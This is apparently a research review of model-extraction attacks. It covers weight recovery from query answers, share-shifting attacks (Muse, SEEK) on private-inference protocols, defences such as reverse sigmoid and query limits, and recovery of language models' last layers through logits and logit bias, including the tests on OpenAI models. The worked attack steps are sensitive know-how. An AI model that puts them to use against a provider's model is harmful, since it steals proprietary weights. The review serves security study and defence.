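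Three theoretical results in the same paper bear on equivalence. The first applies to any query attack, including weight recovery. A small network can return zero everywhere except where k chosen inputs have one particular combination of values. If each input has p possible values, a client must try on the order of p^k combinations to find the exception. With four pixels of 256 levels each, a network only 12 neurons wide can require about 4.3 billion queries. The persistent neurons that hamper label-only attacks are a milder case of the same problem, since they also change behaviour only on rare inputs.

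The second result is that deciding whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard in general, even with the weights of both. A client that has trained a copy therefore has no efficient general way to prove that it is equivalent to the original, and can only sample inputs and count disagreements.

The third is the proof, which Carlini and colleagues also cite, that deep random networks are exponentially hard to learn from statistical summaries. It applies to gradient descent, because each update averages over a batch of examples, but not to weight recovery. However, the proof concerns networks with random weights, and the copies of image classifiers show that trained networks are far easier to imitate on natural data.

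An attacker can also combine weight extraction with training on the model's answers. Biswas and colleagues keep the weight directions that an extraction attack has recovered and train the remaining parameters on labels. On their two CIFAR10 networks, this beat plain distillation on three measures of how similarly the copy and the original behave. But they obtained the weight directions through privileged access, so the comparison shows how much recovered directions help training and leaves open whether a client could obtain them.

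### What encryption takes away from the defender

Dong, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion*, divide existing defences against copying into detecting unusual queries and perturbing the model's answers. Private inference rules out the first kind and limits the second, because the server cannot tailor a perturbation to an answer it does not see. In principle the server could still run a detector inside the encrypted computation, but that would add overhead to every query, and a detector that compares a query with earlier ones would need an encrypted record of them.

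How much encrypting the queries hinders the company's ability to detect an attack depends on the attack. Weight recovery sends long runs of inputs along straight lines, often differing only in the last decimal places, and a server could easily recognise them if they were unencrypted. Papernot's augmented images, which differ from earlier queries by a fixed step in every pixel, might also stand out. The ImageNet attack sent ordinary photographs, each once, so its queries look like those of any customer with a large photo collection. Inspecting them would have revealed little except their number, which the server can still count when the queries are encrypted.

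That leaves query limits and prices as defenses, and they work much better against recovering the weights than against training a copy. According to Tramèr and colleagues, in 2016 Google charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 predictions when other users queried a customer's model. At that rate, some of the attacks above would cost the following.

| Attack | Queries | Cost at $0.50 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
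| MixMatch copy of the CIFAR10 model, 88.79% agreement | 250 | $0.13 |
| ImageNet copy from a tenth of the images | 130,000 | $65 |
| Poor copy of a 3,281-parameter network from answers rounded to 17 bits | 12.2 million | $6,100 |
| Weights of the convolutional layers of LeNet-5 from labels | 2.1 billion | $1.05 million |

A limit of a million queries per customer would stop both attacks on weights but neither of the other attacks. A limit low enough to stop the CIFAR10 copy would make the service useless. Customers can also open several accounts, which are harder to link when the company cannot see the inputs.

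Encryption adds time and traffic to each query, which slows training attacks too. For ResNet-50, a standard image network, Dong and colleagues report 10.1 gibibytes of traffic and 8.7 minutes per query over a long-distance connection. Their protocol runs each query about 5.2 times for checking, so a single run takes about 1.9 gibibytes and 1.7 minutes. At that speed, 250 queries take seven hours, which a patient client could easily manage. Running 130,000 queries one after another would take about 150 days and transfer about 270 terabytes, though running them in parallel would shorten the time. A network with 193 million weights would be slower still.

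The checking in *Fusion* also weakens any limit on the number of queries. It protects clients from a server that cheats, for instance by using a worse model than promised. The client mixes several copies of each real input with public examples whose correct labels it knows, shuffles them and compares the answers. For 512 real inputs, this takes 2,660 runs, consisting of five copies of each input plus 100 public examples. The server must not be able to tell which is which, or it could cheat on the real inputs alone, so it also cannot tell whether a client has left out the duplicates. Since any quota has to allow for customers who do the checking, a client that wants to copy the model can use all 2,660 runs for different inputs.

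### Perturbing the answers inside the network

A company can still build a perturbation into the network itself, since a fixed final layer needs no knowledge of the query. Dong and colleagues do this with a method from earlier work called reverse sigmoid. If y is one of the model's probabilities, the service returns

α · (y − β · (s(γ · s⁻¹(y)) − 1/2)),

where s is the sigmoid function, s⁻¹ is its inverse, β sets the size of the perturbation, γ its shape, and α rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

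With two classes, β = 0.5 and γ = 2, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.66 and 0.34, and 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.504 and 0.496. The order stays the same, so the customer still gets the model's original label. But the reported probabilities hardly change near the decision boundary, so a substitute trained to match them learns little about how sharply the original's probabilities change there. If β times γ exceeds 1, the reported probability of a class falls as the true one rises through 0.5, and inputs near the boundary get a different label.

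Dong and colleagues trained fully connected networks with and without this layer and then trained copies of them. Their headline result, on MNIST, is that the defence lowers the stolen model's accuracy by up to 42.7 percentage points and the company's own model's accuracy by 1.75 percentage points. The next table gives the accuracies at the largest number of queries, about 1.57 million including duplicates.

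| Dataset | Model | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | company's own | 98.53% | 96.78% |
| MNIST | copy, first attack | 95.81% | 58.42% |
| MNIST | copy, second attack | 96.25% | 63.15% |
| CIFAR10 | company's own | 76.31% | 75.34% |
| CIFAR10 | copy, first attack | 71.90% | 40.62% |
| CIFAR10 | copy, second attack | 72.88% | 48.63% |

The layer added less than 1% to running time and traffic. It also lowered the accuracy of the company's model on MNIST by 1.75 points, which more than doubled the share of images the model gets wrong, from 1.47% to 3.22%.

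The protection might not survive a client that knows about it. Such a client can train only on the most probable label. In the MNIST experiment, 96.78% of those labels were correct, and a copy trained on hundreds of thousands of them should do far better than 58%. Dong and colleagues name Papernot's attack as their first. Its published version uses only labels, so they presumably adapted it to train on the perturbed probabilities. Their second is the 2020 attack of Carlini and colleagues, which relies on critical points. The network in *Fusion* appears to have had three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons with quadratic activations, which have no critical points, so this attack must also have been adapted. A client that knows β and γ could also undo the perturbation exactly at settings like those in the example, where every true probability gives a different reported one.

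The rounding experiments showed that small errors in the answers hamper weight recovery. Such errors hamper training less, because training averages over thousands of answers. However, the reverse sigmoid is smooth, so a client can measure through it much as it does through softmax. Random noise would be harder to remove, but if the noise is new for each answer, a client can average it away like random truncation errors. Dong and colleagues also assume that the client follows the protocol, and a final layer that distorts the answers does not stop a client from changing the values in earlier layers.

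## Muse and SEEK: clients that shift their secret shares

In the attacks described so far, the client sends inputs and studies the answers. A client that breaks the protocol can also shift its secret shares to change numbers inside the network while it runs. A protocol with only semi-honest security does not detect this.

Two published attacks use such share shifts to recover a network's weights. Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues published one in 2021, along with Muse, a protocol that blocks it. Their attack needs a service that returns logits. Chen and Fan's 2022 attack, SEEK (short for Safe-Error Extraction), needs only class labels.

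### Controlling what a ReLU passes on

A client that shifts its share once changes a hidden value without learning it. Shifting both before and after a ReLU lets the client replace the hidden value with one it chooses, because a ReLU turns every negative number into zero. If the client subtracts a number larger than any value the neuron takes, the ReLU returns zero. The client can then add any number to its share of the output, and the next layer receives that number.

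In the earlier example modulo 97, the client holds the share 42, the server holds 60 and the hidden value is 5. Suppose hidden values in this network always lie between −20 and 20. The client subtracts 25 from its share, which makes any such value negative, and enters 17 into the ReLU computation. The shares now add up to 77, which stands for −20, so the ReLU outputs 0. The client and server receive new shares of this zero, say 31 and 66. The client adds 7 to its share, and 38 + 66 = 104, which is 7 modulo 97, so the next layer computes with a value the client chose.

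The client must not subtract too much, because a negative value can wrap round to a positive one and pass through the ReLU. For example, a shift of −40 would move a hidden value of −20 to −60, which wraps round to 37.

The client can also cancel the ReLU. If it adds 25 before the ReLU and subtracts 25 afterwards, every value from −20 to 20 comes out unchanged. So for each neuron, the client can choose whether the next layer receives zero, some other number or the neuron's raw value. The shares still hide the intermediate values perfectly, and the weights leak only through the final answers.

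### Ten weights per query from logits

According to Chen and Fan, the client's shifts in the Muse attack turn the network into a linear system, and the client solves for the weights once it has enough inputs and outputs. They say the attack needs 1/n queries per parameter for a service with n classes, and the last layer illustrates why.

Suppose the last layer takes in 512 values and produces 10 class scores. It has 5,120 weights and 10 biases, or 5,130 parameters. In one query, the client sets all 512 of the layer's inputs to zero, and the service returns the ten biases. In the next, the client sets one input to 1 and leaves the others at zero, so each score is a bias plus one weight, and subtracting the biases gives ten weights. Repeating this for the other 511 inputs gives the client the whole layer in 513 queries, or one tenth of a query per parameter. The picture or record the client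 submitted makes no difference.

By shifting its secret shares, the client avoids most of the work required in attacks that follow the protocol. It doesn't have to search for the points where neurons switch on or off, or work out which neuron each point belongs to, and it recovers each weight with its sign.

Low-precision arithmetic does not protect the company's model much either. With 12 fractional bits, an input of exactly 1 returns the stored weight to within the last digit. Noman and colleagues considered rounding the logits to 7 fractional bits safe against clients that only send queries. If the service does this, the client can set the input to 32 instead of 1, so that the answer contains 32 times the weight. After subtracting the rounded bias and dividing by 32, the client knows the weight to within 1/4,096.

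To reach earlier layers, the client cancels every ReLU after the layer it is attacking. The rest of the network is then linear, and the client knows its weights if it has worked backwards from the output. Suppose two neurons with values a and b feed two class scores, 2a + b and a − b. The client sets one input of the neurons' layer to 1 and the others to 0, and the service returns 4 and 5. Adding the two equations gives 3a = 9, so a is 3 and b is −2. If the layer's biases are zero, these are the weights from that input. In an ordinary run, the ReLU would have replaced the −2 with zero.

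A layer usually has more neurons than the service has classes, and ten scores cannot determine 512 unknown values. The client can instead switch off all but ten neurons at a time. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 neurons has 262,656 parameters. Reading all the neurons once takes 52 queries, and the client reads them 513 times, once for the biases and once for each input. The total is 26,676 queries, again about a tenth of a query per parameter. This procedure may differ in detail from the one in Muse, but it fits Chen and Fan's description and the query count they give.

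Fang and colleagues describe the last step more generally. A client that knows a linear layer's inputs and outputs can find the weights by linear regression. They tried this on a fully connected layer of a seven-layer image network, and the mean squared error of the recovered weights and biases stayed below 0.0001.

The client works backwards, using the weights it has already recovered to decode each earlier layer, so errors can build up. Chen and Fan list ten layers as the greatest depth for the Muse attack.

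### Where "22 to 312 times fewer queries" comes from

Xu et al. and Fang et al. both report that the Muse attack recovers all the parameters with far fewer queries than the best black-box attacks. According to Muse's abstract, the attack needs 22 to 312 times fewer queries.

The range closely matches the 2020 results of Carlini and colleagues. Their six test networks each have a single output, so an attack that uses 1/n queries per parameter needs one query per weight. The reduction factor is therefore the number of queries the 2020 attack used per weight. That attack used 65,536 queries for the 210 weights of the network with layers of 10, 10, 10 and 1 neurons, or 312 per weight. For the network with 784 inputs and 32 hidden neurons, it used about 24 per weight, close to the lower end of the range.

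The 2020 results list 140,000 queries for a network with layers of 10, 20, 20 and 1. Such a network has 10·20 + 20·20 + 20 = 620 weights, which works out to about 227 queries per weight. The results list only 420 parameters, which would give about 334 and make the network seem not to fit. The other three networks come to 206, 92 and 30 queries per weight.

If this is the source of the range, its width reflects how much the number of queries the query-only attack needs varies between networks, since the share-shifting attack needs the same number per weight on all six. The reduction in queries would also be about ten times larger on a service with ten classes, because a client that shifts its shares can use the ten outputs to read ten different neurons. A client that follows the protocol cannot do this, and in the method of Abad and colleagues the extra outputs only measure the same neuron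 more precisely.

Query-only attacks published since the 2020 attack still need more queries than attacks that break the protocol. They reach deeper layers, but need far more queries per parameter there. Where they have failed altogether, as in the tests on trained networks with 16-bit arithmetic, the query counts cannot be compared.

### Reading a hidden value from a tie

When the service returns only labels, the client can still set a layer's inputs but no longer sees numerical outputs. SEEK gets the numerical information from ties between classes.

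The client first looks for a set of shifts at which two classes have nearly equal scores. It picks two random sets of shifts that produce different labels, then repeatedly tests the point halfway between them and keeps the half in which the label changes. Chen and Fan call the resulting tie a critical point, but it is unrelated to the switching point of a ReLU.

The client can check for a tie with two queries, because it can also shift the class scores just before the final computation that picks the highest. It adds a tiny amount to one class's score in the first query and to the other's in the second, and each time expects the class it raised as the label. If the two scores have moved apart by more than that amount, one of the queries returns the wrong class.

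Now the client can measure any hidden value y that enters a ReLU.

1. The client subtracts 1 from y. If the tie survives, the ReLU's output was already zero, so y is zero or negative. If the tie breaks, y is positive.
2. If y is negative, the client adds a growing amount to it. Nothing changes until the amount exceeds the distance to zero. If y = −1.3, the tie survives an addition of 1.25 and breaks at 1.35, and halving the interval between them leads to 1.3.
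3. If y is positive, the client subtracts an amount before the ReLU and adds the same amount after it. The two shifts cancel as long as the value entering the ReLU stays positive. If y = 2.4, subtracting and adding 2 gives 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 as before, but subtracting and adding 3 gives 0 + 3 = 3. The tie breaks at 2.4.

The idea comes from safe-error attacks on cryptographic hardware, in which the attacker disturbs one operation and learns something secret from whether the result changes.

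The client only has to notice whether anything has changed, so it doesn't have to understand how the score depends on y, which is a very complicated function if many layers lie between them. Every later number in the network stays exactly the same until the shift reaches the value of y. Chen and Fan therefore call the method independent of depth. They considered mapping the ties directly as the shifts vary, but judged this intractable for layers far from the output.

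### From hidden values to weights

Once the client can read hidden values, it recovers each layer as in the Muse attack. It sets all the layer's inputs to zero and reads the outputs, which are the biases. Then it sets one input to a known value and reads the outputs again. If a neuron's output is −1.3 when all inputs are zero and 2.4 when one input is 2, the weight from that input is (2.4 + 1.3)/2 = 1.85.

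Convolutional layers let the client measure more accurately, because the same kernel applies at every position. If all inputs are zero, every output position in a channel equals the bias. The client shifts the values at all these positions together, and their effects on the tie add up. For a 3 × 3 kernel, the client sets every third input in each direction to a known value, so each output position depends on exactly one nonzero input. On a 56 × 56 grid, each weight then appears at about 350 positions.

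The size of the input also matters, because a small weight is much easier to detect when it is multiplied by a large input. Chen and Fan use the square root of a quarter of the number of weights leading into a neuron. For a 3 × 3 kernel, this is 12 with 64 input channels and about 34 with 512.

Max pooling complicates the attack because neighbouring values can hide the target. The client shifts all the other values far below zero so that only the target can get through. In networks with skip connections, which add an earlier layer's output to a later one, the client must do this on both paths into the layer.

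The last layer has no ReLU after it, so the client compares the scores of different classes instead. With all inputs at zero, the scores are the biases. If two classes tie when the client adds 0.3 more to the second score than to the first, the first bias is 0.3 larger than the second. Repeating this with one nonzero input at a time gives the differences between the classes' weights for that input. For a layer with 512 inputs and 1,000 classes, the client gets 999 · 512 differences for 512,000 weights, so one constant per input remains unknown.

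Chen and Fan note that labels cannot determine these constants, so their attack, which they classify as exact extraction, is exact for every layer but the last. The missing constants do not change the copy's probabilities. A client that follows the protocol and sees only labels also cannot determine the overall scale of the scores, so it cannot tell a confident prediction from a narrow one. The share-shifting client can determine the scale because it knows the size of its own shifts, so a company that returns only labels does not keep its probabilities private from this client.

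### ResNet-18 and 536 million queries

Chen and Fan tested SEEK on ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier with 11.7 million parameters. The attack used an average of 45.8 queries per parameter. The average relative error was 4.35 × 10⁻⁵ (about 0.004%) for the weights and 6.68 × 10⁻⁶ for the biases. The abstract gives a looser bound of 0.03%.

At two queries per tie check, 45.8 queries allow about 23 checks per parameter. This is not far from the minimum for any such search. An error of 4.35 × 10⁻⁵ means knowing about 15 binary digits of the weight, and a client that learns one yes or no per query needs at least 15 queries to learn them.

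The errors were larger in layers closer to the output, except for the last layer. Chen and Fan explain that the check misses a change when a neuron affects the two tied scores equally, because the scores stay tied even after the shift has gone too far. This happens more often near the output, where the relation between a neuron and the scores is simple. Repeating the measurement from a different tie solves the problem. Later convolutional layers also have smaller grids, and so fewer copies of each weight, which may contribute to the error.

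At 45.8 queries per parameter, extracting a network with 11.7 million parameters would take about 536 million queries. These would take 17 years at one per second, which is an optimistic rate, since the protocol of Dong and colleagues was about a hundred times slower on the larger ResNet-50 over a long-distance connection. The client would pay about $268,000 at Google's 2016 price for predictions.

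Many clients can run the attack in parallel because, as Chen and Fan point out, recovering one layer does not require the results for any other layer. A thousand accounts, each sending one query per second, would finish in about six days. The server would still have to run 536 million encrypted inferences, and it could see how heavily these accounts were using the service. Query-only attacks are harder to divide among clients because they need an accurate copy of each layer before they can start on the next.

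Some clients need to extract only the last layer, because companies often take a public model and retrain only that layer for their own classes. With 512 inputs and 10 classes, the layer has 5,130 parameters. At 45.8 queries per parameter, extracting it would take about 235,000 queries, or less than three days at one query per second. If the service returned logits, 513 queries would be enough and would take under nine minutes at the same rate.

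Returning labels instead of logits makes a similar difference for the whole network. ResNet-18 passes 512 values to its last layer, so one answer can contain at most 512 independent numbers about any earlier layer. If the Muse method worked on those earlier layers and recovered 512 numbers per query, extracting all 11.7 million parameters would take about 23,000 queries, or a little over six hours at one query per second.

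### What the experiment leaves out

Chen and Fan ran ResNet-18 in PyTorch rather than inside a private inference protocol. The attack should need the same number of queries inside a protocol, because each shift has the same effect on the hidden values. The experiment provides little evidence about running time, traffic or errors from fixed-point arithmetic.

Fixed-point arithmetic would probably make weight recovery easier in one way and harder in another. Each weight is a whole number of steps, so the client can round its estimate to the nearest one. With 12 fractional bits and an input of 12, neighbouring values of a weight produce outputs 12 steps apart, so an error of five steps still leads to the right weight. But some protocols truncate at random, so the tied scores move slightly from run to run even when the client does nothing. The client would then have to use a larger test amount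 or repeat the checks, and the difficulty would probably grow with depth. Protocols that truncate exactly would not have this problem.

A server could shuffle the neurons before each ReLU computation, so that the client doesn't know which one it is shifting. Chen and Fan expect this to make the attack harder by only a constant factor, but they did not test it. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) gives a related reason to doubt the defense. It studies protocols for transformers, the networks behind most language models, that show the client hidden values in shuffled order. A client can line up differently shuffled lists so that they all follow one common order. It can then extract the weights without knowing which order this is, because a network with reordered neurons gives the same answers. The paper tests the attack on two small language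 models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2.

According to Chen and Fan, SEEK also works for other piecewise linear activation functions, such as the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant. For functions that are linear over only part of their input range, the client can shift the hidden value into that part.

### Comparing with clients that follow the rules

Chen and Fan compare SEEK with earlier attacks in a table of queries per parameter.

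| Attack | Method | Goal | Service returns | Greatest depth | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | training | functional equivalence | logits | 2 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Tramèr and colleagues | weight recovery | functional equivalence | labels | 1 | 20 to 50 |
| Tramèr and colleagues | training | fidelity | labels | 3 | about 100 |
| Papernot and colleagues | training | fidelity | labels | unlimited | below 1 |
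| Jagielski and colleagues | training | fidelity | labels | unlimited | far below 1 |
| Jagielski and colleagues | weight recovery | functional equivalence | logits | 2 | about 10 |
| Carlini and colleagues | weight recovery | functional equivalence | logits | 4 | about 200 |
| Muse | share shifts | exact weights | logits | 10 | 1/number of classes |
| SEEK | share shifts | exact weights | labels | unlimited | about 50 |

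The training rows don't measure recovered weights. Jagielski and colleagues used about 1/400 as many queries as SEEK to train their ImageNet copy, but the copy fell well short of equivalence. SEEK's "unlimited" depth follows from how the method works, but the experiment covers only one 18-layer network.

SEEK needs a quarter as many queries as the 2020 attack, even though it uses only labels and the 2020 attack uses logits. In 2022, no query-only attack recovered the weights of deep networks from labels, so the table has no comparable query-only attack for SEEK. The closest entry, at 20 to 50 queries per parameter, is for models with a single layer.

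Later label-only attacks allow a better comparison. The 2026 attack on the convolutional layers of LeNet-5 needed about 800,000 queries per parameter, against SEEK's 46. It recovered the weights far more precisely, with errors of about 10⁻¹¹, but this explains little of the difference. Going from SEEK's precision to 10⁻¹¹ means halving the error about 22 more times, which takes 44 more queries per parameter if the arithmetic is precise enough.

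The 2026 attack of Ito and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They collected 400,000 dual points, where the boundary between two labels bends, for each network with six hidden layers of 16 neurons. If the networks had the usual 784 inputs, measuring the boundary's tilt on both sides of every point takes more than 600 million binary searches, each of many queries, to recover about 14,000 weights. SEEK used fewer queries, 536 million in total, on the much larger ResNet-18.

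The gap is so large because an honest client can measure a neuron only at inputs that make it switch, and it has to reach deep neurons through all the layers before them. These limits cause both the shortage of equations that Liu and colleagues found in deep layers and the trouble with persistent neurons that Ito and colleagues described in 2025. Ito and colleagues' 2026 paper describes another problem, unreachable weights. A weight is unreachable when the neuron it comes from is always off at the inputs where the neuron it leads to switches.

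None of these obstacles affects a client that shifts its shares. It can set the inputs of any layer directly, turn on neurons that are normally off, and push a neuron that is always on below zero. It can also read the weights of dead neurons, which never affect any answer.

Other ways of getting information about individual neurons seem to help similarly. Qaiss and colleagues mention an attack by Coqueret and colleagues that uses electromagnetic measurements to tell whether individual ReLUs are on or off. This lets the attacker split a network that is not fully connected into parts and recover each part separately. The measurements require physical access to the machine, whereas a client of a private inference service can shift its shares remotely.

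## Language models: what logits give away and what an isolated block would

Most of the networks in the attacks described so far were image classifiers built from ReLUs. Language models are transformers, which take text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and return a score for every token that could come next. A transformer turns each token into a vector, often a few thousand numbers long, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Attention blocks mix information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks process each vector separately. Residual connections add each block's input to its output. At the end, a linear layer turns the last token's vector into the scores, which are called logits.

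*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) explains why the attacks on ReLU networks do not work on production language models. A client can submit only tokens, so it can't change an input by a tiny amount. Transformers use other activations, mostly smooth ones without switching points, and the attacks cannot handle attention or the normalisation steps that rescale each vector. Production models are also orders of magnitude larger, and their services return answers with limited precision. A client can still train a copy on a language model's answers, as with image classifiers, but to recover weights it has to start from the last layer.

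### How logits reveal the last layer

The last layer multiplies a hidden vector of length h, the hidden width, by a matrix W with one row per token. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. For example, the open model Llama 7B has 32,000 tokens and a hidden width of 4,096, so 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 logits in each answer.

Suppose a model has four tokens and a hidden width of 2, and its output matrix W has rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). One prompt gives the hidden vector (1, 2) and the logits (1, 2, 3, 0). Another gives (3, 1) and the logits (3, 1, 4, 5). A third gives the logits (5, 0, 5, 10), which are twice the second set minus the first. The client sees only the logits, but it can tell that the third set adds no new direction. No later set will add one either. The logits have rank 2, so the hidden width is 2.

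The first two answers also give the client a version of the layer. Written side by side as columns, they form a matrix with rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). This is W multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix that the client doesn't know. A model with this last layer, and hidden vectors changed to compensate, would give the same answers. The client therefore recovers W only up to an unknown matrix, which for Llama 7B has about 17 million entries. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues prove that no client can recover W exactly from the logits of a transformer with residual connections.

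Rounding errors obscure the rank, so the client computes how much each independent direction contributes to the answers and looks for the sharpest drop. On five of six open models, this gave the hidden width to within 1. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues treat a service that returns every logit as a warm-up case because they knew of no production service that did so. But a private inference protocol that returns logits is such a service. An honest client could copy the last layer of a model like Llama 7B in little more than 4,096 queries. That layer has 131 million weights, less than 2% of the model's total. The client would recover 32,000 weights per query, the same rate as the Muse attack, which recovers a last layer by shifting shares. The copy would differ from the real layer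 by an unknown linear transformation, and breaking the protocol would reveal only that transformation in addition.

### The attack on OpenAI's models

In early 2024, commercial services returned less. OpenAI's API returned the logprobs (logarithms of the probabilities) of the five most likely tokens, and customers could set a logit bias, a number that the service adds to a chosen token's logit before the softmax.

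Suppose the most likely token has a logit of 5 and another has −2, too low for its logprob to be returned. Adding a bias of 10 raises the second token's logit to 8, and its logprob comes back 3 higher than the first token's. Subtracting the bias shows that its original logit is 7 lower. One query can do this for four tokens. Repeating it for the whole vocabulary gives the complete logits for one prompt, up to a constant added to all of them.

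With OpenAI's permission, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues ran the attack on five of its models.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

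OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked that the last two not be published. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.

The attack also works without logprobs. The client raises a token's bias until the service returns that token, and the bias at which this happens shows how far the token's logit was behind the highest one. Searching for many tokens at once took 3.7 queries per logit for 18 bits of precision.

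### How the interfaces changed

OpenAI and Google gradually changed their APIs after Carlini, Paleka and colleagues told them about the attack. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) still describes an OpenAI interface with a logit bias and the logprob of the most likely token, which together are enough to find any other token's logprob by bisection. By October 2025, according to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that gave access to logprobs, and only for a handful of models through workarounds. In the OpenAI user forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the GPT-5 series' error message that reasoning models do not support logprobs.

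*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) reports that major providers have removed or restricted the logit bias and that the 2024 attacks fail without it. It also presents a method that estimates a model's hidden width, depth and parameter count from weaker access, so these restrictions protect the layer's weights better than the model's size.

If a service still accepts biases, a client can learn a lot about the model from the returned tokens alone. The attacks above recover the differences between logits but not the constant they share. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recover the constant from rounding. In 32-bit floating point, numbers between 16 and 32 are twice as far apart as numbers between 8 and 16, so the result of adding a bias depends on where the logit lies. When two tokens nearly tie,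 this difference in rounding can change which token is returned. A client that knows the logits' approximate range can recover a pair of them exactly in at most 52 queries. In a separate experiment, Chen and Gong extracted a small model's last layer, up to a linear change, from tokens alone. Fixed-point numbers have the same spacing everywhere, so a protocol that adds in fixed point should not have the rounding leak.

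If a private inference service returns only the most likely token, a client that deviates from the protocol can create its own logit bias by shifting its shares of the scores before the final computation, as in SEEK. Adding 10 to its share of one token's score has the same effect as a logit bias of 10. Removing the bias setting from the provider's interface wouldn't prevent this if the protocol has only semi-honest security. At 3.7 queries per logit, copying Llama 7B's last layer this way would take about 485 million queries, compared with little more than 4,096 if the service returned logits. This is an inference from how share shifts work, and none of these papers tested it on a protocol.

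### A feed-forward block on its own

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond the last layer. In August 2026, Shi and Fu recovered weights from inside a language model, but only by querying a single block directly (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*).

Many current models use gated linear units (GLUs) in their feed-forward blocks. Such a block multiplies its input x by two matrices, passes one of the products through an activation σ, multiplies the two results entry by entry and applies a third matrix:

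y = W_o(σ(W_g·x) ⊙ (W_u·x)).

Each hidden unit has gate weights (a row of W_g), value weights (a row of W_u) and outgoing weights (a column of W_o). The activation is often the SiLU, σ(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)), which has no bend to search for.

The attack compares the block's outputs at x and −x. Take one unit with a single input, a gate weight of 2, a value weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 1. It returns 5.28 at x = 1 and 0.72 at x = −1, so half the sum is 3 and half the difference is 2.28. With a gate weight of −2, the outputs would be −0.72 and −5.28, so half the sum would be −3 but half the difference would still be 2.28. The sum therefore reveals the sign of the gate weight, and the attack can study the difference without knowing that sign.

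The difference gives the size c of the gate weight and the product C of the value and outgoing weights. For small positive inputs x, half the difference is close to (c²C/4)·x³, and for large ones it is close to (cC/2)·x². In the example both coefficients equal 3, so c²C = 12 and cC = 6, which gives c = 2 and C = 3.

With many units and inputs, the attacker must first find the direction of each unit's gate weights. Shi and Fu do this by measuring curvature. With four queries around a point, the attacker measures how the slope along one input changes as another input moves. Repeating this for all pairs of inputs gives a matrix for each output, and every hidden unit contributes a piece that depends only on its gate weights. The attacker collects such matrices at 64 points and searches for pieces of that form. The search sometimes returned too few directions or the same one twice, and Shi and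 Fu repaired these cases using measurements they already had.

The main target was Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 3,072 hidden units per feed-forward block. The attack took 9.9 million queries for 192 of the block's 1,024 inputs. Extending it to all the inputs and refining the result brought the total to 28.5 million, or about four queries per weight recovered. Each query returns a whole vector, so this figure is not directly comparable with those for attacks on a single output. The recovered weights cover 128 of the block's 1,024 outputs.

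The next table gives the median error on fresh random inputs, relative to the size of the block's output.

| Target | Arithmetic | Inputs, hidden units and outputs covered | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, six layers | 64-bit | 1,024, 3,072 and 128 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Llama-3.2-1B, one layer | 64-bit | 256, 8,192 and 128 | 0.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B, one layer | 64-bit | 1,152, 6,912 and 1,152 | 0.5% |
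| T5-v1.1-small, one layer | 32-bit | 192, 1,024 and 512 | 0.3% |
| Kshana-170M, one layer | 16-bit | 192, 1,536 and 576 | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, one layer | 16-bit (bfloat16) | 192, 3,072 and 512 | 4.6% |

Shi and Fu ran Qwen, Llama and Gemma in 64-bit arithmetic, but these models store their weights in 16 bits, so the runs are less realistic than they look. In the 64-bit Qwen runs, 84% to 97% of the recovered weights were within one rounding step of the stored ones. On Gemma, about 60% of the larger weights matched exactly. When they ran Qwen in 16 bits, only 2.2% of the weights matched exactly, and at least one gate direction was almost completely wrong.

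The 16-bit results are still better than those for ReLU networks, where Abad and colleagues found that recovered weights pointed about 50 degrees away from the true ones. The block's smoothness probably helps, because a smooth block has no switching points for a wide step between queries to cross. Shi and Fu widened their steps from 0.003 to 5 or 10 when they rounded the block's answers to 16 bits.

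In these experiments, the attacker chooses the exact vector that enters the block, reads the complete vector that leaves it, and knows the block's dimensions and activation function. Shi and Fu say that this is not an attack on a model's API, and that recovering a block's output from the model's final output remains unsolved.

### Attention with chosen vectors

At least a single attention head, the basic unit of an attention block, is easier to invert than it looks. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies a head that compares the last vector q in a sequence with each vector x_i. The head computes the score x_i·Wq, turns the scores into weights with softmax and returns the weighted average of the values x_i·v. The unknowns are the matrix W and the vector v.

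Suppose the vectors have length 1, so W and v are single numbers. The client sends the sequence (1) and receives 2. A single item must have a weight of 1, so v = 2. Then the client sends (2, 1) and receives 3.5. The two items have values 4 and 2, so the first must have a weight of 0.75 to give that output. With two items, softmax reduces to the sigmoid of the difference between their scores, which here is 2W − W = W. Inverting the sigmoid gives W = ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. For vectors of length d, the method takes d queries for v and d² for W.

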